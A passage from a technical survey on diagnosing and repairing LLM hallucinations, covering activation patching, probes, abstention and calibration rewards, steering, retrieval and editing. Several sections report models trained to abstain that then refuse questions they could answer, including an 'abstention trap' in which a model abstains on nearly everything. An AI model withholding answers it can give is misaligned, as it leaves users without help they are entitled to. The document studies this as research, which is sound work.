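| A patched | 8 | 6 | 9 | −1 | 2 |
| B patched | 9 | 11 | 6 | 5 | −2 |

Patching A makes the model abstain but leaves the gap between the false and true answers unchanged, so A helps explain why the model answered rather than abstained. Patching B makes the model answer correctly but leaves the margin unchanged, so B helps explain why it said "Blur" rather than "Oasis". An investigator who measured only the margin would miss B's role in the fabrication, and one who measured only the gap would miss A's.

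When Nguyen and colleagues trained their gates, they compared the same two tokens throughout, which made the computation more stable. If the investigator did this with "Blur" and "I", patching B would seem to lower the margin from 5 to 3, even though the model favored answering over abstaining as strongly as before. Recalculating the margin with whichever answer now scores highest avoids this mistake.

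When an answer is longer than one token, the investigator has to choose where to measure. The false title that Haiku gave and the title of a paper that Karpathy did co-write both begin with "ImageNet". Comparing their first tokens would show no gap, so the investigator would have to compare "Classification" with "Large", where the titles diverge.

### Pitfalls of patching

A patch that damages the model can look like a repair. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the wrong answer usually has a high score in the run that receives the patch, so anything that pushes all the scores closer together will reduce its lead. If a patch gave "Blur", "Oasis" and thousands of unrelated tokens about the same score, the gap between the two bands' scores would close without the model recovering the fact. The investigator should therefore check the individual scores as well as the difference.

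Patching can only reveal components that behave differently on the two prompts being compared. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between a sentence about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden. This can locate components that deal with the two leaders, but not those that work the same way in both sentences, such as components that represent the fact that the answer is a country. Similarly, patching between Haiku's runs on Karpathy and Batson would miss whatever makes the model tend to abstain in every conversation, because it is active in both runs.

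Patching a component's activity from an abstaining run into a fabricating one tests whether that component is enough to produce an abstention. Patching in the other direction tests whether the abstention depends on it. If a model abstains only when two signals are both present, adding one of them to a run that lacks both will not produce an abstention, but removing either from an abstaining run will stop it. If either signal is enough by itself, adding one will produce an abstention, and removing one from a run that has both will not stop it.

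Some models also compensate for damage. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup attention heads that take over when an experimenter disables the head that normally does a task. In one study, the backups restored about 70% of the lost effect, so the disabled head seemed much less important than it was.

Two reasonable measures of the same contrast can point to different places. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), an experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL measured effects using both the probability of the answer and the difference between two tokens' scores. A ratio describing how strongly the effects were concentrated at the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with the score difference. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several measures, and they trust the score difference most when the measures disagree. One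 reason is that raising a token's score by 2 can add 1 or 40 percentage points to its probability, depending on its starting probability.

### Pitfalls of probing

A probe is a classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's internal activity, such as whether its answer will be wrong. A probe can predict wrong answers without detecting anything about what the model knows. For example, if a model is good at science and bad at history, a probe can predict many of its errors by recognising the subject of the question.

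Seo and colleagues measured this effect with a small text encoder that was given only the question. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, a classifier using the encoder predicted the errors of Llama 3 8B with an AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.888 for a probe of Llama's own activity. On subjects that had not appeared in training, the classifier's score fell to 0.576 and the probe's to 0.703. The probe therefore detected some information beyond the question, but much less than its original score suggested. Kazei's comparison of internal activity with features of the question guards against overestimating a probe in the same way.

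A detection method can also score well because the test set reveals which answers are hallucinated. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six test sets, four of which put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. On one of these four, HaluEval, a simple comparison of the answers' wording reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using the model. The other two sets contained answers that models had written freely, and most methods did little better than chance on them. Two trained probes reached about 0.91 on one of those sets, HaluBench, but every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on the other, RAGTruth. Before using a probe on an incident, an investigator should test it on freely written answers to similar questions.

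Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the information is present. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes could detect hallucinations from a model's activity, but steering that activity did not correct them. But the failure of one steering method doesn't prove that a signal has no causal role.

Investigators should also distinguish between a model's reasons for declining to answer. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for ambiguous questions, limits of the model's knowledge, and safety. A patch from a run where the model refused a harmful request might lower the commit-abstain margin, because "I" and "Sorry" can open a refusal as well as an abstention. Investigators would learn little from that patch about how the model responds when it lacks a fact.

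### What a closed model's interface allows

The first five steps need only prompts and replies, so an investigator can use them on commercial models, whose weights are usually private. Calderon and colleagues ran their encoding tests this way on closed GPT and Gemini models. The main difficulty is knowing what produced each reply, since a provider may update the model or let it search the web or think before answering.

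Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, controlled some of these factors. They confirmed which model was replying, switched off tools and conversation history, and set the sampling temperature to 0 to reduce randomness. They rejected any reply for which the provider reported hidden reasoning. They also checked for replies that had stopped early, and excluded Gemini 2.5 Pro from their main analysis because a third of its answers broke off mid-sentence. To reproduce an incident, an investigator should first restore the original settings, including any tools or thinking, then switch them off one at a time.

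One test combines permission to answer with missing information. The model reads a document with one value blacked out and has to answer a question about that value. The control restored the value and repeated the question. Nearly all the models then answered almost perfectly, so poor reading can't explain why some of them had invented the missing value. The control doesn't test recall, because the restored document contains the answer.

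Comparison questions should be of the same kind as the question in the incident, because whether a model admits that a document lacks a value is a poor guide to whether it will abstain about an unfamiliar person. Among the 14 models in the main analysis, Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth on questions about invented people, places and works but first on documents with a missing value. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked first on the invented subjects and eleventh on the documents.

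Asking the model how confident it is provides weaker evidence. Kim and colleagues found that models from several families gave high confidence scores to wrong answers. Şenol and colleagues asked for confidence in a separate turn and told models to report 0 if they had given no answer. Depending on the model, between 7% and 80% of abstentions got a 0. Some of the other scores may have reflected confidence in the decision to abstain, so the investigator can't treat them all as estimates of how likely an answer is to be correct.

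Some interfaces also report the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. An investigator can use these to calculate the commit-abstain margin or the gap between two answers without access to the model's weights. This works only if both of the tokens being compared appear in the list.

An investigator can't change a model's internal activity through the interface. They could show that a closed model abstains less often as the names in its questions become more famous, which would support an explanation based on recognition. But Lindsey and colleagues could link Haiku's answer about Karpathy to its "known answer" features only because they could suppress those features and see the model abstain.

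## What repairs does each explanation call for?

An investigator who finds that Haiku could have abstained on the question about Karpathy has a reason to change which questions the model answers, while one who finds that it had a real title stored has a reason to improve its recall. A hypothetical test of 1,000 questions shows how much the results of these repairs can differ.

Suppose a model that never abstains is asked 1,000 questions and answers 300 correctly. It has encoded the answers to another 200 but can't recall them, and it never encoded the answers to the remaining 500, so it gives 700 wrong answers. A perfect abstention repair would replace all 700 with "I don't know" and keep the 300 correct answers. A perfect recall repair would let the model recall the 200 answers it has encoded, but it wouldn't supply the 500 it never encoded.

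| Repair | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 300 | 700 | 0 |
| perfect abstention | 300 | 0 | 700 |
| perfect recall | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| both | 500 | 0 | 500 |

If only one repair is made, the better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points, the abstention repair scores 300 and the recall repair scores 500 − 500c. The recall repair is better when c is below 0.4. The harm might be that low in a pub quiz, but surely not in legal citations. Accuracy-only grading sets c to zero, so it would show no benefit from the abstention repair.

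In practice, abstention training usually removes some correct answers along with the fabrications, and extra information can make a model answer questions on which it used to abstain. We therefore need the rates of correct answers, fabrications and abstentions to judge a repair.

### Rewards for abstaining

The most direct way to make a model abstain instead of fabricating an answer is to change the reward in training. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained it with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several replies to each question, then makes those with above-average rewards for the group more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

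Suppose a group contains three wrong answers and one abstention. If only correct answers earn a reward, all four replies score the same and the model learns nothing from them. With the three-way reward, the group's average reward is −0.75, so the abstention becomes more likely and the wrong answers less likely.

The three-way reward is the penalty formula with a 50% confidence threshold, so even a perfectly trained model would abstain on a question it could answer correctly 40% of the time.

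*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared this reward with several alternatives. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B answering Natural Questions without seeing any documents, as percentages of all questions.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, but permission to abstain | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 |
| reward for correct answers only | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 |
| fixed three-way reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 |
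| KARL's adaptive reward | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 |
| "I don't know" examples | 24.8 | 18.4 | 56.8 |

Compared with the untrained model, the fixed three-way reward reduced wrong answers by 43.8 percentage points and correct answers by only 3.8. But the same model answered 56.3% of questions correctly when it was rewarded only for correct answers. Compared with that version, the three-way reward produced 32.2 points fewer wrong answers and 21.4 points fewer correct ones. If both versions could have answered the same questions, about 40% of the abstentions replaced a correct answer. A 50% threshold could easily produce that result without any fault in the model's judgement.

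KARL's reward depends on whether the model seems able to answer the question. Abstaining earns −1, the same as a wrong answer, if at least one reply in the group is correct, and +1 if none is. By the stricter comparison, this reduced wrong answers by 27.0 points and correct answers by 13.6 points. It lost about one correct answer for every two wrong ones it removed, while the fixed reward lost about two for every three.

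Gao and colleagues also identified an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of replies contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so a fixed reward keeps pushing the model to abstain. In one setting with small training batches, the model ended up abstaining on everything. All the replies in each group then earned the same reward, so learning stopped.

To avoid this, they first reward only correct answers on half of the questions and use the adaptive reward on the rest. Later, they use the adaptive reward on every question. When they rewarded only correct answers on every question in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining altogether and never started again, because the later stage had no abstentions to reward.

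Making the abstention reward smaller doesn't necessarily stop a model from abstaining on nearly every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent, a model that looks things up in several steps before replying. They gave it 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining. When they trained the agent without first showing it examples of successful searches, it abstained on 99.9% of questions. The training algorithm, GRPO, probably explains this, because it divides differences in reward by their spread within each group of responses to the same question. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, a reward of 0.05 therefore has the same effect as a reward of 1.

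They had more success with an abstention reward based on the difficulty of the question:

abstention reward = 1 − p^γ,

where p is how often an earlier version of the model answered the question correctly, and γ is a number that they call the "courage" factor. With γ = 1, the model should abstain when p is below 50%. With γ = 0.2, the threshold falls to about 25%. They also adjust the reward during training if the model abstains too often or too rarely overall.

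With γ = 0.2, an agent that had started from example searches answered 52.9% of questions correctly, down from 55.2%. Its wrong answers fell from 43.6% to 27.9%, and its abstentions rose from 1.2% to 19.2%. It lost about one correct answer for every seven wrong answers it avoided, a much better trade-off than KARL's. But deciding when to abstain may be easier for a search agent, because its context shows when a search found nothing useful.

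### Rewards for accurate confidence

Instead of rewarding abstention directly, developers can train a model to report how likely its answer is to be right and let a user or another program set the threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

R = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence.

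Under this reward, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true chance of being right. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p, where it comes to p², which increases with p. The model would earn nothing by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence.

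Damani and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining information from several paragraphs. They removed some of the needed paragraphs, so the model often had incomplete evidence. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 under a reward for correct answers only. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% under that reward.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained the small model Qwen3 4B with a similar reward. They also tried the proposal by Kalai and colleagues to state a confidence threshold in the instructions and penalise wrong answers accordingly. This failed in preliminary tests, where the model abstained too often even at a threshold of zero, and changing the threshold barely affected its behaviour. Rewarding stated confidence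 worked better.

Researchers trained a model only on mathematics and then tested it on SimpleQA's factual questions, counting a stated confidence below 50% as an abstention. The share of questions where it either answered correctly or abstained when its answer would have been wrong rose from 14% to 54%. Its accuracy when it had to answer stayed at about 6%, so it could have abstained needlessly on only about 6% of questions. Wrong answers therefore fell from at least 80% of questions to at most 46%. This is strong evidence that a repair can teach a model to abstain without adding knowledge, although the model still fabricated answers to at least 40% of the questions.

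*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of reward. Its penalty for a wrong answer grows with the probability the model gave to the answer's words. The reward for abstaining is higher if the model's other attempts at the question suggest that it is right less than half the time. For example, abstaining earns about 0.44 with one correct and five wrong attempts, and −0.44 with five correct and one wrong.

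The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, calculated from the reported scores. This time, the model had five retrieved passages for each question.

| Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct answers only | 49.5 | 50.5 | 0.1 |
| fixed three-way | 33.7 | 19.4 | 46.9 |
| CalibraRL | 26.5 | 12.1 | 61.4 |

The model gave the fewest wrong answers with CalibraRL, but compared with the fixed reward, correct answers fell by about as much as wrong ones. The score of correct minus wrong answers was therefore almost the same, at 14.4 for CalibraRL and 14.3 for the fixed reward. On this test, CalibraRL mainly made the model more cautious. Its advantage was clearer with Qwen 2.5 7B, where the same score averaged 20.9 over three sets of questions, compared with 15.4 for the fixed reward.

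### Examples, steering and instructions

Fine-tuning on "I don't know" examples is simpler than designing a reward, but it can generalise badly. One version, R-Tuning, relabels the training questions that a model can't answer, much as Gekhman and colleagues did. In the KARL experiments, Llama gave fewer correct answers and more wrong ones after R-Tuning than after training with the fixed three-way reward.

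The damage was worse on other tasks. On the multiple-choice science questions of ARC-Challenge, Llama's correct answers fell from 81.7% to 10.3%, and it abstained on 87.8%. When Wei and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics problems, correct answers fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The model had evidently learned to say "I don't know" to many questions it could have answered correctly.

Steering avoids retraining but can reduce the number of correct answers, as Kazei's push towards abstaining did in Qwen. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) try to limit this loss with a gate. They identify features associated with abstaining and with answering, then raise the abstention features and lower the answering features while the model reads the prompt. The gate strengthens this push when the abstention features are already active and weakens it when they are not.

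On questions about images, their method balanced correct answers and abstentions better than rejecting answers with high uncertainty did. It helped less on multiple-choice questions that lacked the correct option and on MuSiQue's multi-document questions. A single push towards abstention may not suit every reason a question can't be answered. Another option is an external policy, like the one Nguyen and colleagues trained on circuit activity, though most of that policy's benefit came from fewer needless abstentions.

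An instruction is the easiest repair to make. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, told older GPT models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. GPT-4o's wrong answers fell from 30% to 0% on 50 questions, but it also abstained on one of the only ten answerable questions.

### Supplying facts the model lacks

If a model never encoded a fact, a developer can supply it by retrieving documents and adding them to the prompt. Wei and colleagues tested untrained models with and without retrieved documents on four sets of questions. The averages below include abstentions calculated from their other figures.

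| Model | Documents | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | no | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | yes | 38.6 | 46.5 | 14.9 |

Retrieval seems to have replaced some of Qwen's wrong answers with correct ones. Llama gave more correct answers but no fewer wrong ones, because it abstained less. The effect was clearest on MuSiQue, where Llama's wrong answers rose from 64.7% to 73.0%, while its correct answers rose only from 10.5% to 12.5%. The documents seem to have made Llama more willing to answer even when they lacked the information it needed or it couldn't find the answer in them.

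Training models to use documents helps with that second problem. After training that rewarded only correct answers, Llama averaged 52.2% correct with documents and 36.7% without them. Documents therefore raised accuracy by 15.5 points, compared with 5.6 before the training. Many of them probably contained an answer that the untrained model failed to use.

Developers can also add facts by further training, but this risks damaging facts the model already has. The experiments with invented places showed that new facts interfere most with similar existing ones. Editing the model's weights directly is more selective. ROME, a method Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, alters the weights in one layer so that a model links a subject to a new answer. Roi Cohen and colleagues found in 2023 that such edits often fail to update other facts that follow from the edited one. For example, after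 an edit that changes the name of a company's chief executive, the model might still give the old name when answering related questions.

Editing also requires someone to know which fact is missing and what the true answer is, so it is better suited to correcting a known, repeated error than to supplying the 500 missing facts in the invented test. If a developer already has those facts in a database, letting the model look them up avoids the risk of changing its weights.

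### Making stored facts easier to produce

Extended thinking is the obvious repair for recall failures. At the rates Calderon and colleagues measured, it would recover 80–130 of the 200 unrecalled facts in the invented test and fewer than 100 of the 500 missing facts. Even in the best case, about 470 of the 700 wrong answers would remain unless the model also learned to abstain.

Thinking can also introduce errors. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that facts invented during thinking make a false final answer more likely. Choosing lines of reasoning without hallucinated facts improved accuracy, but a system needs some way to check the factual statements in them.

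The benefit also depends on the task. In *HalluWorld* (2026), thinking reduced Claude Opus 4.6's error rate from 3.7% to 1.7% on questions it could settle by reading the supplied material closely, but raised its hallucination rate from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions about what would happen next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar pattern. The increase may occur because a longer prediction gives a model more opportunities to invent intermediate events. These questions test reasoning about a described situation, so the result doesn't show that thinking harms factual recall.

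Reinforcement learning may improve recall too. When Gao and colleagues rewarded Llama for correct answers to general questions, its accuracy on biomedical questions rose from 55.8% to 66.0%. Before training, it had abstained on only 0.3% of the biomedical questions, so nearly all of the added correct answers replaced wrong ones. The general questions probably didn't teach it that much biomedicine. Fine-tuning it on the true answers to general questions instead slightly lowered its biomedical accuracy, to 53.4%.

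This is likely because reinforcement learning can reward only answers the model already produces at least occasionally, whereas fine-tuning can also train it to imitate answers it has no basis for. Another language model graded the answers, so part of the gain might come from changes in their phrasing. The gain also doesn't always carry over to new subjects. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, rewarding correct answers on HotpotQA barely changed average accuracy on six other sets of questions.

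### Resisting misleading material

When something in the prompt overrides a fact the model knows, adding another document may only add more text that competes with that fact. Instructing the model to be factual despite errors in the prompt can help. Simhi and colleagues found that this corrected some errors when the model knew the answer, but almost none when it didn't. The instruction could cause an error if the prompt is right and the model's stored fact is out of date.

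Training can make a model less likely to give a wrong answer that the question suggests. Wei and colleagues tested comparison questions such as "Which is larger, A or B?", which encourage a model to pick one of the named options. After training with the three-way reward, Llama's correct answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9% and its wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5%.

Filters that look for inconsistent answers help less when the source material is misleading. Hintsanen gave models ten questions with two contradictory sources, so the right response was to abstain. A filter checked whether the model repeated its answer, kept to it when the question was reworded, and used words from the sources. GPT-4o-mini still gave unsupported answers to seven of the ten questions. It consistently followed one source, so its answers passed the checks.

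### What goes wrong when the repair doesn't fit

Abstention training can stop a model from giving correct answers it could have produced. After training with the fixed three-way reward, Qwen 2.5 7B answered only 11.9% of Natural Questions correctly and abstained on 83.0%. It had answered 23.0% correctly before training, and it answered 37.0% correctly when trained with a reward for correct answers only. *CalibraRL* provides more direct evidence of needless caution. It sampled further replies to questions on which Llama had abstained. On some of those questions, more than half of the attempted answers were correct, and on a few nearly all were.

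How a developer decides what a model knows affects which questions the model learns to abstain on. Suppose the developer tests the model in the invented example without letting it think, then trains it to abstain on all 700 questions it got wrong. The developer would have labelled the 200 unrecalled facts as unknown. Even if a later version could recall them by thinking, it might still abstain because of that training. KARL's adaptive reward reduces this problem by checking the model's answers throughout training, but the model could still learn to abstain on a fact that none of its attempts retrieve.

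Adding knowledge has the opposite weakness, because the model may keep guessing about whatever remains missing. Wei and colleagues examined questions that almost none of the methods they compared could answer correctly, taken from CRAG, a benchmark for models that use retrieved documents. With documents available, the Llama model trained only for correct answers hallucinated on nearly all of these questions. The one trained with the three-way reward abstained on 84.5% and answered the other 15.5% incorrectly. Better retrieval might have made some of the questions answerable, but it wouldn't have taught the model to recognise those it still couldn't answer.

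Retrieval is also an indirect way to reach a fact that the model has already encoded. On Natural Questions, adding documents raised the untrained Llama's accuracy only from 43.9% to 44.9%, while training it to give correct answers without documents raised its accuracy to 47.4%. If the model has encoded a fact, thinking or training might therefore recover it without requiring a search or risking a misleading document.

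### Repairs that cross the boundary

Retrieval can still repair a recall failure, because the model can copy the answer from a document. Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions reached 59.5% when it had both documents and training for correct answers. If retrieval fixes an error, that is therefore poor evidence that the fact was missing from the model. A failed repair is also hard to interpret, because the search may have returned the wrong documents or the model may have failed to use the right ones.

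A reward designed to encourage abstention can also increase correct answers. Wei and colleagues trained Llama on CRAG with and without documents. The table shows how its replies changed.

| Documents | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | none | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 |
| no | three-way reward | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |
| yes | none | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| yes | correct answers only | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
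| yes | three-way reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

Without documents, the three-way reward cut wrong answers sharply with a small loss of correct ones, as we would expect of an abstention repair. With documents, it cut wrong answers by 24.1 points and raised correct ones by 7.8, probably because the +1 for correct answers also taught the model to use the documents better.

The reward given only for correct answers makes it possible to separate these effects. It raised Llama's accuracy with documents by 11.5 points but almost eliminated abstention. Compared with that reward, the three-way reward lowered the share of correct answers by 3.7 points and the share of wrong answers by 20.1 points. Encouraging correct answers and making abstention better than a wrong answer still have opposing effects, even though a developer can do both in a single round of training.
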